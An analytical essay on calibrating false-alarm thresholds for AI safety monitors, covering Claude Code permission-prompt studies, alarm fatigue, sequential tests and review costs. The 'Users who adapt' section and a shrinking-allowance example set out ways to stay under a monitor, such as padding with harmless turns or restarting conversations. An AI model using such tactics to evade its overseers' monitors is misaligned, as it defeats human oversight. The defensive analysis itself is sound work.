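The most direct evidence from an AI product comes from Claude Code, which can ask users for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how well people check these requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

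The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Combining the testers' decisions with the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. Neither the testers nor the classifier stopped the other 110. Willison stresses that the classifier alone still lets 11% through.

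Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Of these users, 62% have turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

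The approval rate by itself doesn't show carelessness. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%. Users did reject some plans, but they may have done so because they wanted to build something differently, not because the plans were dangerous. The planted commands are better evidence, because the right answer was known.

Anthropic has an interest in the result. It published the study in the post announcing that the classifier would become the default, and it promotes the classifier as a way to let its models work longer without interruption. The setting was also artificial, because the testers weren't working on their own code. A dangerous command couldn't damage anything they cared about, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Knowing that they were being evaluated may also have made them more careful. It is unclear which effect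 was larger.

The drop from 17% to 5% is the result most relevant to long conversations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned session length, or the position of the dangerous command, at random. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been different from the start. Suppose 80% of testers are careful and block 20% of dangerous commands, while the other 20% click quickly and block 5%. The average early on is 17%. If only the quick clickers get through 50 prompts, the average after that is 5% even though nobody has become less careful.

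The study also gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Figures from elsewhere allow a rough estimate. If the testers rejected harmless prompts as often as ordinary users reject prompts, about 3% of the time, their d′ was about 0.8, which means they were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. Even if the classifier wrongly blocked 10% of harmless commands, far more than the 0.4% in Anthropic's March test, its d′ would be about 2.5. The classifier's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

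Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

A permission prompt appears because a command is of a type that needs approval, not because something in the conversation seems wrong. The user also wants the work to continue, and approving is the quickest way to do that. A relative who receives an alert about self-harm has neither of these reasons to dismiss it, so we can't use the 13.6% to estimate how many conversation alerts people would act on.

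### Users, reviewers and relatives

A user who repeatedly sees the same crisis-line message is like a doctor who repeatedly sees the same drug alert. Both can tell immediately whether it applies, and if they dismissed it the first time, they will probably dismiss it again. But a dismissed crisis message may still help if the user remembers the number months later, which override rates don't measure. The nearest evidence is a randomized trial, cited by Ancker and colleagues, of public health messages sent by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week lowered recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%. If the same is true of crisis messages, repeating one on every suspicious turn could make it less memorable.

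Paid reviewers can read the flagged conversation, so they resemble the students who could check an alarm. They are more likely to overlook a harmful conversation among hundreds of harmless ones, as the radiologists did with cancers, than to ignore alarms. A provider could measure how often this happens by adding known harmful conversations to the queue and counting how many the reviewers miss. Telling reviewers the answers afterwards might help them catch more, but the luggage experiments suggest they would also wrongly escalate more harmless conversations.

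Parents and trusted contacts often can't see what set off an alert. Neither could the students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, and almost half of them stopped responding when at most half the alarms were correct. But those students lost only two points for a miss, whereas a parent who ignores a true alert could lose a child. Parents can also check an alert by asking the child, though the conversation may be uncomfortable. They may receive only two or three alerts in total, too few to learn how reliable the monitor is, so a single false alarm could shape their opinion of it.

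Disaster agencies also send warnings to people who receive few of them. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that when a hazard has many false alarms, warnings about it become less effective at prompting people to act in advance, and that agencies can reduce scepticism by being open. A chatbot provider could tell a contact afterwards that an alert was false and what caused it, but an honest explanation might reveal more of the conversation than the user wants the contact to know.

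## Methods that control false alarms over a whole conversation

Several statistical methods limit the chance of any false alarm in a harmless conversation, instead of the chance on each turn. The provider chooses an allowance α, such as 1%, and sets the monitor so that

P(at least one alarm, if the conversation is harmless) ≤ α.

Some of these methods keep false alarms within the limit however long the conversation lasts. All of them make the monitor miss more harmful conversations or catch them later.

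### Dividing the allowance among turns

If no conversation can exceed n turns, the provider can allow each turn a false-alarm probability of α/n. The chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the chances on each turn, so it stays within α even if the turns are related. An allowance of 1% over 100 turns leaves 0.01% per turn. At that rate, as calculated earlier, a monitor with d′ = 3 catches a single harmful turn 24% of the time.

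Without a maximum length, the shares have to shrink so that they never add up to more than α. One way is to give turn t a share of α/(t(t + 1)), because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. For α = 1% and d′ = 3, this gives:

| Turn | Allowance | Hit rate on that turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.009% | 23% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 4% |

An attacker could exploit this by chatting about the weather for 100 turns before asking for anything dangerous.

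Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, calculated how much sensitivity a monitor loses when it divides its false-alarm allowance among repeated checks. The monitor tracks the accuracy of a chatbot's answers by averaging the last 20, and accuracy starts at 80%. If it checks once with a 5% allowance, it can detect a drop of 24 percentage points four times out of five. If it checks after each of 67 turns and divides the 5% among them, the drop has to be 38 points to be detected as often.

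Dividing the allowance among turns makes the threshold stricter than necessary when false alarms cluster. If one ambiguous passage sets off ten alarms, all ten count toward the sum, although they affect only one conversation. The provider also needs tens of thousands of harmless turns to accurately set a threshold that only one in 10,000 crosses.

### Calibrating one threshold on whole conversations

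A provider can avoid both problems by counting conversations instead of turns. It collects n harmless conversations, scores every turn, and keeps only the score that indicates the most danger in each conversation. It then sets the threshold so that few of these n scores cross it.

Schirmer and colleagues choose the threshold with a method called conformal risk control. Let R(λ) be the share of the n harmless conversations with at least one alarm at threshold λ. The provider uses the most sensitive threshold for which

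[n/(n + 1)] × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If k of the n conversations have an alarm, the left side is (k + 1)/(n + 1). The extra 1 accounts for the next conversation. If that conversation comes from the same source as the others, its most dangerous score is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores. The conversation sets off an alarm only if its score ranks in the top k + 1, which has probability (k + 1)/(n + 1).

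Even if no calibration conversation has an alarm, the left side is still 1/(n + 1), so the provider needs

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

For a target of 0.05%, the provider needs at least 1/0.0005 − 1 = 1,999 harmless conversations in the calibration set. With fewer, no threshold qualifies and the monitor can never raise an alarm. If there are exactly 1,999, the threshold must be strict enough that none of them triggers an alarm. To allow nine alarms in the calibration set, the provider needs 19,999 conversations.

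Using only the minimum number of conversations is risky because the formula guarantees the false alarm rate only on average over all the calibration sets the provider might have drawn. With 1,999 conversations and no alarms among them, there is a 37% chance that the true rate is above 0.05%, and a 14% chance that it is more than double that. The threshold also depends entirely on the most dangerous-looking conversation in the set. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, an unchecked sample of this size has an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful conversation. The provider might then set the threshold just high enough to let that conversation and others like it through.

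A stricter version limits the chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, show that to keep the true rate within α with probability 1 − δ, the provider needs at least

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

harmless conversations. For α = 0.05% and δ = 5%, that is 5,990. The same reasoning shows how little a small test can prove. After n harmless conversations without an alarm, Şenol notes, the true rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. For 12 conversations, that is 22%.

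Calibrating on whole conversations accounts for clustered false alarms even if the provider doesn't know how they cluster, because the calibration conversations already contain the clusters. If false alarms come in bursts of ten, allowing them in 1% of 100-turn conversations permits a per-turn rate of about 0.1%, instead of the 0.01% permitted if they were independent. At the higher rate, a monitor with d′ = 3 catches 46% of single harmful turns instead of 24%.

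The method can also limit misses if the provider calibrates on harmful conversations instead and picks the strictest threshold that still catches enough of them. But the provider then has no control over false alarms. If no threshold meets both targets, the provider needs a better detector or has to relax one target.

### Multiplying the evidence

A monitor with a single threshold doesn't flag a turn that scores just below it, even if ten such turns come in a row. Sequential tests add up this weaker evidence, using the likelihood ratio (harmful over harmless) of each turn's score.

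Suppose a monitor marks turns as suspicious, and that it marks 30% of turns in harmful conversations and 10% in harmless ones. A suspicious turn then has a likelihood ratio of 30/10 = 3, and any other turn has a ratio of 70/90, or about 0.78. The monitor starts at 1 and multiplies by the ratio after each turn:

M_t = L₁ × L₂ × … × L_t.

It raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, which is 100 for α = 1%. If every turn is suspicious, M goes 3, 9, 27, 81, 243, and the alarm comes at turn 5.

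The false alarm guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, a 1939 result that *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains in terms of betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each turn that the conversation is harmful, at odds that would be fair if it were harmless. Each turn multiplies the gambler's money by the likelihood ratio. In a harmless conversation the ratio averages 1 (here, 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78), so the gambler can't end up with more than $1 on average, whatever rule they use for when to stop. If the chance of ever reaching $100 were above 1%, the gambler could stop at $100 and end up with more than $1 on average. So the chance is at most 1%, however long the conversation lasts.

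The alarm rarely comes as early as turn 5, because in a typical harmful conversation only 30% of turns are suspicious. At that rate, the logarithm of M rises by an average of 0.15 per turn. The alarm sounds when it reaches log 100, or 4.6, which takes about 30 turns. By then the chatbot has given about 29 replies.

If a conversation's maximum length is known, the alarm threshold can be lower than 1/α. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate this threshold, but warns that the false-alarm guarantee may fail if monitoring continues past that length.

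In practice, nobody knows the true likelihood ratios. E-valuator, the method of Sadhuka and colleagues, estimates them by training a classifier for each step on past sequences of scores. It is meant to detect when an AI agent will reach a wrong answer, so a false alarm means flagging a run that would have succeeded. When the researchers combined the estimated ratios with a variant of Ville's threshold, the false alarm rate exceeded the allowance on four of six datasets. Schirmer and colleagues also found rates above the allowance on mathematics problems when they used the 1/α threshold, at allowances of 5% and 10%.

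E-valuator's main version therefore sets its threshold from the highest value that M reaches in each successful calibration run, rather than using 1/α. This is the same idea as calibrating on whole conversations, with accumulated evidence in place of a single turn's score. It needs more data, though. Sadhuka and colleagues reserve a tenth of the false-alarm allowance for the risk of an unlucky calibration set. With that split, a 0.05% target would take about 22,000 harmless conversations, plus others for estimating the ratios.

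### When a conversation turns harmful midway

Multiplying ratios works best if a conversation is harmful from the start. Suppose instead that it is harmless for 60 turns, six of which look suspicious by chance. M is then 3⁶ × 0.78⁵⁴, or about 0.0009. If every turn from then on is suspicious, M takes 11 turns instead of five to reach 100, because the harmless turns lowered it.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, removes this handicap. It adds the logarithms of the ratios and resets to zero whenever the total would become negative:

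G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + log L_t).

The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold h. A long harmless stretch leaves G near zero, so new evidence counts in full.

The usual guarantee for a cumulative sum is weaker than Ville's. It sets only a lower limit on the average run length, which is the average number of turns before a false alarm. If the threshold h is log γ, the average is at least γ turns, according to *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). With a threshold of log 100, false alarms could therefore occur every 100 turns on average, or about once per 100-turn conversation. A harmless conversation that never ended would eventually have a false alarm.

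The average can also be misleading. A monitor that went off on the first turn in half of harmless conversations, and after 20,000 turns in the other half, would have an average run length of about 10,000 turns. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) reports an argument that the chance of a false alarm within a fixed window is a better measure for many surveillance tasks. The natural window for a chatbot is the whole conversation.

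A provider can get such a limit by combining the cumulative sum with the first method. G reaches h only if the product of ratios from some starting turn reaches e^h. By Ville's inequality, the chance of that is at most e^(−h) for each starting turn. A conversation of up to 100 turns has at most 100 possible starting turns, so limiting the chance to 0.01% for each keeps the total chance of a false alarm within 1%. The product then has to reach 10,000, which takes nine suspicious turns in a row.

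For conversations of unlimited length, the shares can shrink as before. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) does this to detect when a model's predictions stop being well calibrated. The method adds up the evidence from every possible starting turn τ, weighted by 1/(τ(τ + 1)), so harm that begins later needs more evidence to raise an alarm. If it begins at turn 61, a product of 61 × 62/0.01, or about 378,000, is always enough.

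The table shows how many suspicious turns in a row each method needs in the running example, with α = 1%.

| Method | Harm from turn 1 | Harm from turn 61 | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of ratios | 5 | 11 | 1% at any length |
| Farran's weighted sum | 5 | At most 12 | 1% at any length |
| Cumulative sum | 9 | At most 9 | 1% up to 100 turns |

Making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay. As the threshold rises, the average run length grows exponentially, but the delay grows only linearly. To make false alarms ten times rarer, the provider adds log 10, or 2.3, to the threshold. This adds about two turns of delay if every turn is suspicious, or about 15 in a typical harmful conversation. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that when false alarms are very rare, the cumulative sum's worst-case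 delay is close to the shortest any method can achieve.

All this assumes that G tends to fall during harmless conversations. *SafeDream* (2026) uses a cumulative sum to detect jailbreaks spread over several turns. It adds up each turn's risk score (as log-odds) minus the average for harmless conversations. If the provider subtracts exactly that average, G has no tendency to fall, and because it can't go negative, random variation makes it drift upward. If the scores vary by one unit from turn to turn and are independent, G averages about 8 after 100 turns and 25 after 1,000. Any fixed threshold would eventually flag harmless conversations just for being long, so the provider should subtract somewhat more than the average.

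The resets also mean that Ville's inequality doesn't apply to G directly. For this reason, *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026), which uses a detector for text degenerating into repetition, says that the detector's false alarms have to be calibrated and reported from data. A chatbot provider could do the same by recording the highest value of G in each harmless calibration conversation.

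### One threshold against E-valuator

Schirmer and colleagues compared the single calibrated threshold with E-valuator on two sets of harmful and harmless text. The first was Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried over several turns to get a chatbot to say something harmful. Llama Guard scored the conversation so far at each turn. The second was FineHarm, where a small model trained for the purpose scored each reply token by token. FineHarm consists of single exchanges, so that test provides little evidence about long conversations.

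All the monitors kept their false alarm rates within the allowance on both datasets. The paper shows the hit rates and delays in plots. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news article about the paper, gives these figures for an allowance of 20%:

| Data and monitor | Harmful cases detected | Average point of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming, single threshold | 32% | 26% of the way through |
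| Red teaming, E-valuator | 54% | 55% of the way through |
| FineHarm, single threshold | About 99.5% | 14% of the way through |
| FineHarm, E-valuator | About 99.5% | 14% of the way through |

The paper's text doesn't give these numbers, but it describes the same pattern for red teaming, where E-valuator detected more and the single threshold detected earlier. For FineHarm, the paper reports that the single threshold detected the most and was also faster, whereas the article reports a tie. The article also wrongly describes FineHarm as multi-turn.

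On the red-teaming data, the single threshold's delay is half of E-valuator's, but the delay counts only conversations that the monitor caught. E-valuator caught many more, and the additional ones were probably harder to recognize early. If we count a missed conversation as running to its end, the single threshold lets through 0.32 × 26% + 0.68 × 100%, or about 76% of the average harmful conversation, and E-valuator lets through about the same.

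The better method depends on when the harm happens. If the dangerous details come in the first few replies, early alarms are more useful. If they come at the end, E-valuator prevents more harm, because it stops 54 of every 100 conversations before they finish, compared with 32 for the other method.

This may also explain why Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite for speed. On mathematics problems with an allowance of 30%, E-valuator stopped failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps, while the alternatives, including a single calibrated threshold, took at least 6.8. Their average seems to cover all failing runs, so a method that misses many of them looks slow. The two papers also used different models and scoring systems.

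The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. On the red-teaming data, a monitor that flagged conversations at random would catch 20% of the harmful ones at a 20% false alarm rate, so the single threshold's 32% is poor. With the specially trained scorer on FineHarm, both methods caught nearly all the harmful cases.

An allowance of 20% is also 400 times the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's weapons monitor. If the red-teaming scores followed the standard signal detection model, E-valuator's 54% hit rate would correspond to a d′ of about 0.9, and its hit rate at 0.05% false alarms would be about 1%. These experiments support the guarantees at large allowances, but don't show that either method would be useful at the false alarm rates a chatbot provider needs.

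### New kinds of traffic

Every guarantee based on calibration assumes that new harmless conversations resemble those in the calibration set. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they don't by setting the thresholds of several jailbreak detectors to flag 5% of prompts from a curated set of instructions, then running the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless user prompts, depending on which language model it was monitoring.

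Recalibrating that detector on real prompts brought its false alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But its average hit rate across 12 kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57% for one of the models. The original hit rate was high partly because the detector was raising far more false alarms than intended. The tests used single prompts, so they don't measure how false alarms would build up over a conversation.

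If the harmless traffic shifts by a total variation distance of v, the false alarm rate is at most the target rate α plus v, according to *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies the method to phishing emails. Total variation distance is the largest difference between any event's probability in the old traffic and its probability in the new traffic. If one harmless conversation in 100 is now of a kind that was missing from the calibration set, v is at most 1%, which could raise the false alarm rate from a target of 0.05% to 1.05%, or 21 times the target. If the missing 1% were nursing students revising toxicology, the monitor might flag all of them.

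Monitoring traffic for changes helps, but slowly. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), a check for changes in how inputs relate to correct answers detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 samples only 11.3% of the time. By the time such a check reacted, the provider would have interrupted many harmless conversations.

### Conversations longer than the calibration set

A provider that calibrates a monitor on short conversations and then uses it on long ones also faces traffic that differs from its calibration data. Suppose it sets the false alarm rate per conversation at 1% using ten-turn conversations. If turns are independent, the rate for 100-turn conversations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

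The guarantee is an average over all conversations, so long conversations can have a much higher false-alarm rate even when the calibration set includes them. Suppose 90% of harmless conversations have ten turns and 10% have 100. A false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per turn would meet a provider's overall target of 1%, but the monitor would interrupt about 0.5% of the short conversations and 5% of the long ones.

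A provider can divide the false-alarm allowance among stretches of the conversation, such as turns 1 to 10, 11 to 100 and 101 to 1,000. It then calibrates a separate threshold for each stretch, using only harmless conversations that got that far. This limits false alarms for long conversations as a group, but calibration requires thousands of harmless conversations for each stretch, and long ones are rare.

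E-valuator has a similar gap. For steps beyond the longest example in its training data, it reuses the classifier from the last step with data. Ville's inequality would still hold if the resulting ratios were correct, but there would be no data to check them against.

Calibrating on conversations of the wrong length can also make a system too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026) set upper limits for the cost of AI requests using short conversations and applied them to long ones. Costs were supposed to stay within the limits 90% of the time but did so 98.8% of the time, so the limits were too high and the system rejected work needlessly. A method that kept adjusting the limits brought the figure to 90.0%. This method works for costs because the true cost is known soon after each forecast. A safety monitor gets no such feedback unless somebody reads the conversation and decides whether it was harmful.

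Scores may also rise over a long conversation for harmless reasons, which can cause a cumulative sum to raise a false alarm. Şenol found a similar problem when testing quality monitors on 100-turn dialogues. The models' accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, even in dialogues whose questions never got harder. Those dialogues were meant to be the normal baseline, but for most of the monitors that tracked accuracy, no threshold kept false alarms on them within 5%. A threshold that worked for one model could also fail for another. In a version of the test without the early collapse, one cumulative sum raised no alarms in 12 steady dialogues with GPT-4o-mini, but three in 12 with Llama-3 70B.

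### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying ratios turn by turn is valid only if each ratio takes the earlier turns into account. Suppose a monitor rereads the whole conversation at every turn, and one ambiguous passage makes every later turn look suspicious. If the provider multiplies M by 3 at each of those turns, M reaches 243 after five turns, although the one passage justifies only a factor of 3. If 10% of harmless conversations contain such a passage, about 10% will set off a false alarm instead of the intended 1%.

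The correct ratio for the second reading is close to 1, because a passage that looked suspicious once will look suspicious again in any conversation. E-valuator avoids the mistake of treating turns as independent by estimating the ratio for the whole sequence of scores. Dividing the false-alarm allowance and calibrating on whole conversations are also safe, since neither assumes independence.

A calibration set of 1,999 conversations also contains much less information if 100 people wrote them than if 1,999 people did. A single toxicologist who wrote 20 of them could determine the threshold, or the set might include no toxicologists. The provider could sample one conversation per user to get close to what the formula assumes.

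### Users who adapt

An attacker who learns how the monitor works can stay below its threshold. In the running example, an ordinary turn lowers the cumulative sum by 0.25 and a suspicious one raises it by 1.10, so five ordinary turns after each suspicious one bring it back to zero. The attacker can also start a new conversation after every four suspicious turns, when the product of ratios is 81, still below the threshold of 100. Carrying evidence over between conversations would prevent this, but then harmless users with a long history would need the same protection from false alarms as harmless users in a long conversation.

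These tactics lower the hit rate without affecting the limit on false alarms. Harmless users who rephrase refused questions can push false alarms above that limit, because a calibration set collected while the monitor was silent contains no such conversations. The provider could recalibrate using conversations in which the live monitor has intervened.

### Harm that is complete in one turn

Accumulating evidence helps little if one reply gives the user everything they need. Hospitals face a similar tradeoff when they delay bedside alarms. But a patient's oxygen level may recover during the delay, while a chatbot can't take back a reply the user has read.

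The table compares a single threshold with a cumulative sum for two kinds of harm. The comparison assumes conversations of up to 100 turns, a 1% allowance for false alarms, independent turns, and normally distributed scores.

| | One harmful turn, d′ = 3 | 20 harmful turns in a row, d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 24% caught | 6% caught |
| Cumulative sum | About 6% caught | More than half caught |

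The single threshold is four times as likely as the cumulative sum to catch one clearly harmful turn, but the cumulative sum is much better at catching a long series of turns that each look only slightly suspicious, such as a request that an attacker has split across many turns.

A provider worried about both lone harmful turns and slow harm can run both monitors and give each half of the false-alarm allowance. The single threshold then catches 19% of lone harmful turns instead of 24%. The cumulative sum takes between one and two more turns on average to detect slow harm, and still catches more than half of it within 20 turns.

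## Choosing thresholds when all the costs are counted

The signal detection formula for the best threshold assumes that someone acts on every alarm, that users stay after a false one, and that a person's fifth false alarm does no more harm than the first. Hospital studies, laboratory experiments and users' complaints give reasons to doubt these assumptions. Without them, the best threshold is usually higher. How much higher depends on what the alarm triggers, so a provider needs a different threshold for each action.

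### Adding three terms to the cost rule

The basic rule is to raise an alarm when the probability of harm, p, is above f / (f + m), where f is the harm from a false alarm and m is the harm from a miss. Now suppose that people act on a correct alarm with probability r, that a false alarm makes the user leave with probability u, and that each departure does harm V. With b for the base rate, H for the hit rate and A for the false alarm rate, the average cost per case is

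bm(1 − rH) + (1 − b)A(f + uV).

The first part is the harm from cases that the monitor missed or that people ignored, and the second is the harm from false alarms. If some users get several false alarms and the later ones do more harm, f has to be the average harm across all false alarms.

If r, u, V and f don't depend on the threshold, the rule becomes

p > (f + uV) / (f + uV + rm).

In the earlier example, d′ is 3, one case in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If people acted on only half of the correct alarms, and users leaving doubled the harm from each false alarm, the likelihood ratio required to raise an alarm would increase from 10 to 40. The best threshold would move from 2.27 to 2.73. This would lower the false alarm rate from 1.17% to 0.32% and the hit rate from 77% to 61%.

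But r probably depends on the threshold, because people respond less when most alarms are false. Weather forecasters have the same problem. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) presents a version of the cost rule in which the share of people who comply with a warning depends on the threshold for issuing it. The simple formula no longer gives the best threshold, because issuing one more doubtful warning adds a small chance of a hit but also weakens the response to every other warning.

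*Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté‐Cornell, 1986) includes people's memory of past alerts and lead time in a similar model. A system that warns earlier gives people more time to act, but it has less evidence and so raises more false alerts. The same tradeoff applies to a conversation monitor that raises an alarm at turn 3 instead of turn 30.

### When people act on only some alarms

With the formula's threshold of 2.27, the monitor catches 77 of the 100 harmful cases in a million, and 0.65% of its alarms are correct. With a stricter threshold of 3.29, it catches 39, and about 7% of its alarms are correct. The stricter threshold therefore stops more harmful cases if people are more than twice as likely to act on each of its alarms as on each alarm from the lower threshold.

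That comparison leaves out the harm from false alarms, and the loose threshold produces about 11,200 more of them than the strict one. If people act on every alarm from the strict threshold, then at the example's costs the loose threshold is worthwhile only if they act on at least about 65% of its correct alarms. That figure falls to about 59% if a false alarm does harm only when somebody acts on it.

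The next table assumes that people act on a larger share of correct alarms as precision rises. The formula is r = P / (P + 0.02), where r is the share of correct alarms people act on and P is precision, so they act on half of the correct alarms when 2% of alarms are correct. These response rates are invented, and no study has measured this curve for alerts about AI conversations.

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Precision | Assumed response rate | Harmful cases acted on, out of 100 |
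|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17% | 77% | 0.65% | 25% | 19 |
| 0.13% | 50% | 3.6% | 64% | 32 |
| 0.05% | 39% | 7.2% | 78% | 30 |
| 0.003% | 16% | 33% | 94% | 15 |

Under this assumption, the second of the four thresholds is best, and its false alarm rate is about a ninth of the rate the simple formula recommends. Lowering the false alarm rate much further doesn't help, because a better response to flagged cases can't make up for the cases the monitor never flags.

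The choice of threshold depends on the response rate for correct alarms, which can be much higher than the average rate. The Philadelphia nurses, for example, quickly reached the few patients who needed them. If reviewers who can read the conversation are similarly good at picking out the real cases, r stays high and the loose threshold is better for them. A friend who receives a two-line text message has much less information, so their response rate could fall as steeply as in the table, or more steeply.

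### Users who leave and alarms that repeat

When a user leaves, the provider loses a customer and the user loses the service, including any protection from self-harm that the monitor provided.

The loose threshold produces 11,700 false alarms in a million conversations. Suppose that 1% of them make a user leave, and that each of those 117 users would otherwise have had another 500 conversations. At the average base rate, about six of those 58,500 conversations would have been harmful, and the monitor would have caught four or five of them. That is far fewer than the 77 it catches in the million.

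But people who set off a self-harm monitor by mistake often write about distress, and some of them will be in danger later. If their future conversations were 20 times as likely to be harmful as the average, the monitor would have caught about 90 cases among them, more than the 77. The strict threshold would drive away about five people and miss about two future cases. These numbers are also assumptions, and a person who moves to another chatbot may find a monitor there. Even so, return rates among distressed users seem worth measuring before anyone lowers a self-harm threshold. They matter little for weapons monitors, because a biology student who leaves was not going to build a weapon.

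False alarms do more harm when they fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose a person's first false alarm does one unit of harm, the second two, the third three, and so on. Four false alarms would then do 10 units of harm if one person got them all, but only four units if four people got one each. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, 1% of them on sensitive subjects, the 4,990 false alarms would do about 12,900 units of harm, 92% of it to people in the sensitive conversations. The same number of alarms spread at random across all the conversations would do about 5,100 units.

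Repeated false alarms may also affect the people who receive warnings. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note on disaster warnings, distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones and advises that the public's response to the next warning usually doesn't fall if people understand why the false alarm happened. A chatbot provider could also reduce repetition by setting the monitor to stop raising alarms about a passage once a reviewer has judged it harmless. The provider shouldn't exempt the whole account, since an attacker could then build up a clean record before attempting anything harmful.

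### Why automatic blocking is different

When a monitor blocks a request by itself, r is 1 no matter how many of its earlier blocks were mistakes, so low precision doesn't weaken the response. This is a good reason to let automatic systems handle alarms that are nearly always false.

The other two terms still apply, because each false block denies a user an answer and some users leave. If departures double the harm from a false alarm, the best threshold in the example rises from 2.27 to 2.50, even though every alarm takes effect. The false alarm rate then drops to 0.62% and the hit rate to 69%. A provider that looks only at whether its blocks work, as one might with Fable 5's broad blocking of biology, will set the threshold too low. Its staff don't get tired of the false alarms, so they feel no pressure to raise it.

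### A threshold for each action

The harm from a false alarm ranges from a few seconds lost to an unneeded helpline number to an unneeded police visit. The benefit of a correct alarm varies less, so more severe actions should require a much higher probability of danger. The table gives invented values, in units of the harm from one unneeded helpline message. The third column already allows for alarms that nobody acts on.

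| Action | Harm if the alarm is false | Harm prevented if it is correct | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Notify a friend or relative | 300 | 3,000 | 9% |
| Call the police | 3,000 | 5,000 | 38% |

With d′ = 3 and one harmful case in 10,000, a threshold strict enough for reporting to the police would catch only 8% of harmful cases. If the provider also used it to decide when to show a helpline number, 92 of every 100 people in danger would not see the number. With a threshold suited to the helpline, 58 of every 100 would see it, but using that threshold for police reports too would produce about 2,500 false reports per million conversations.

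Human review lets a provider start from a loose threshold and still be strict about serious actions. If reviewers read every alarm at the loose threshold and passed on 90% of the harmful conversations and 2% of the harmless ones, they would pass on 69 correct alarms and 234 false ones, raising precision from 0.65% to 23%. According to the table, that is enough to notify a relative but not to call the police. If investigators then looked into those 303 cases and kept 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, they would end with 62 correct cases and about 12 false ones, or 84% precision.

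The reviewers would have to read almost 11,800 of every million conversations, which would take about 980 hours at five minutes each. The calculation also assumes that reviewers and investigators make unrelated mistakes, but a novelist's realistic murder plot could fool both.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a staged process for handling potential violence. Automated tools flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or escalate the case. A limited subset of cases gets a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal a ban. OpenAI gives no error rates for any stage.

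### What a 1% error rate would do at ChatGPT's scale

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that comes to 1.2 million people a week, as ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported.

The other 798.8 million users showed no such signs. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them each week, it would produce about 8 million false alerts a week. If it also caught 90% of the users who did show signs, it would produce about 1.1 million correct alerts, so about 12% of all alerts would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.14% of users without signs each week. At the 1% rate, a user who showed no signs all year would have about a 41% chance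 of at least one false alert, if errors were independent from week to week.

No provider could send alerts like these straight to relatives, and reviewing them would also be hard. At five minutes per alert, 9 million alerts would require about 19,000 full-time reviewers. Even if the monitor made no mistakes, the 1.2 million real cases would require about 2,500 reviewers.

The estimate of 0.15% is uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot, and it accepts some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. If its method wrongly counted 0.05% of users, about 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false positives. Signs of suicidal planning also don't necessarily mean that someone else should be told. For many of these people, a good answer and a helpline number may be the best response.

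### Trusted Contact

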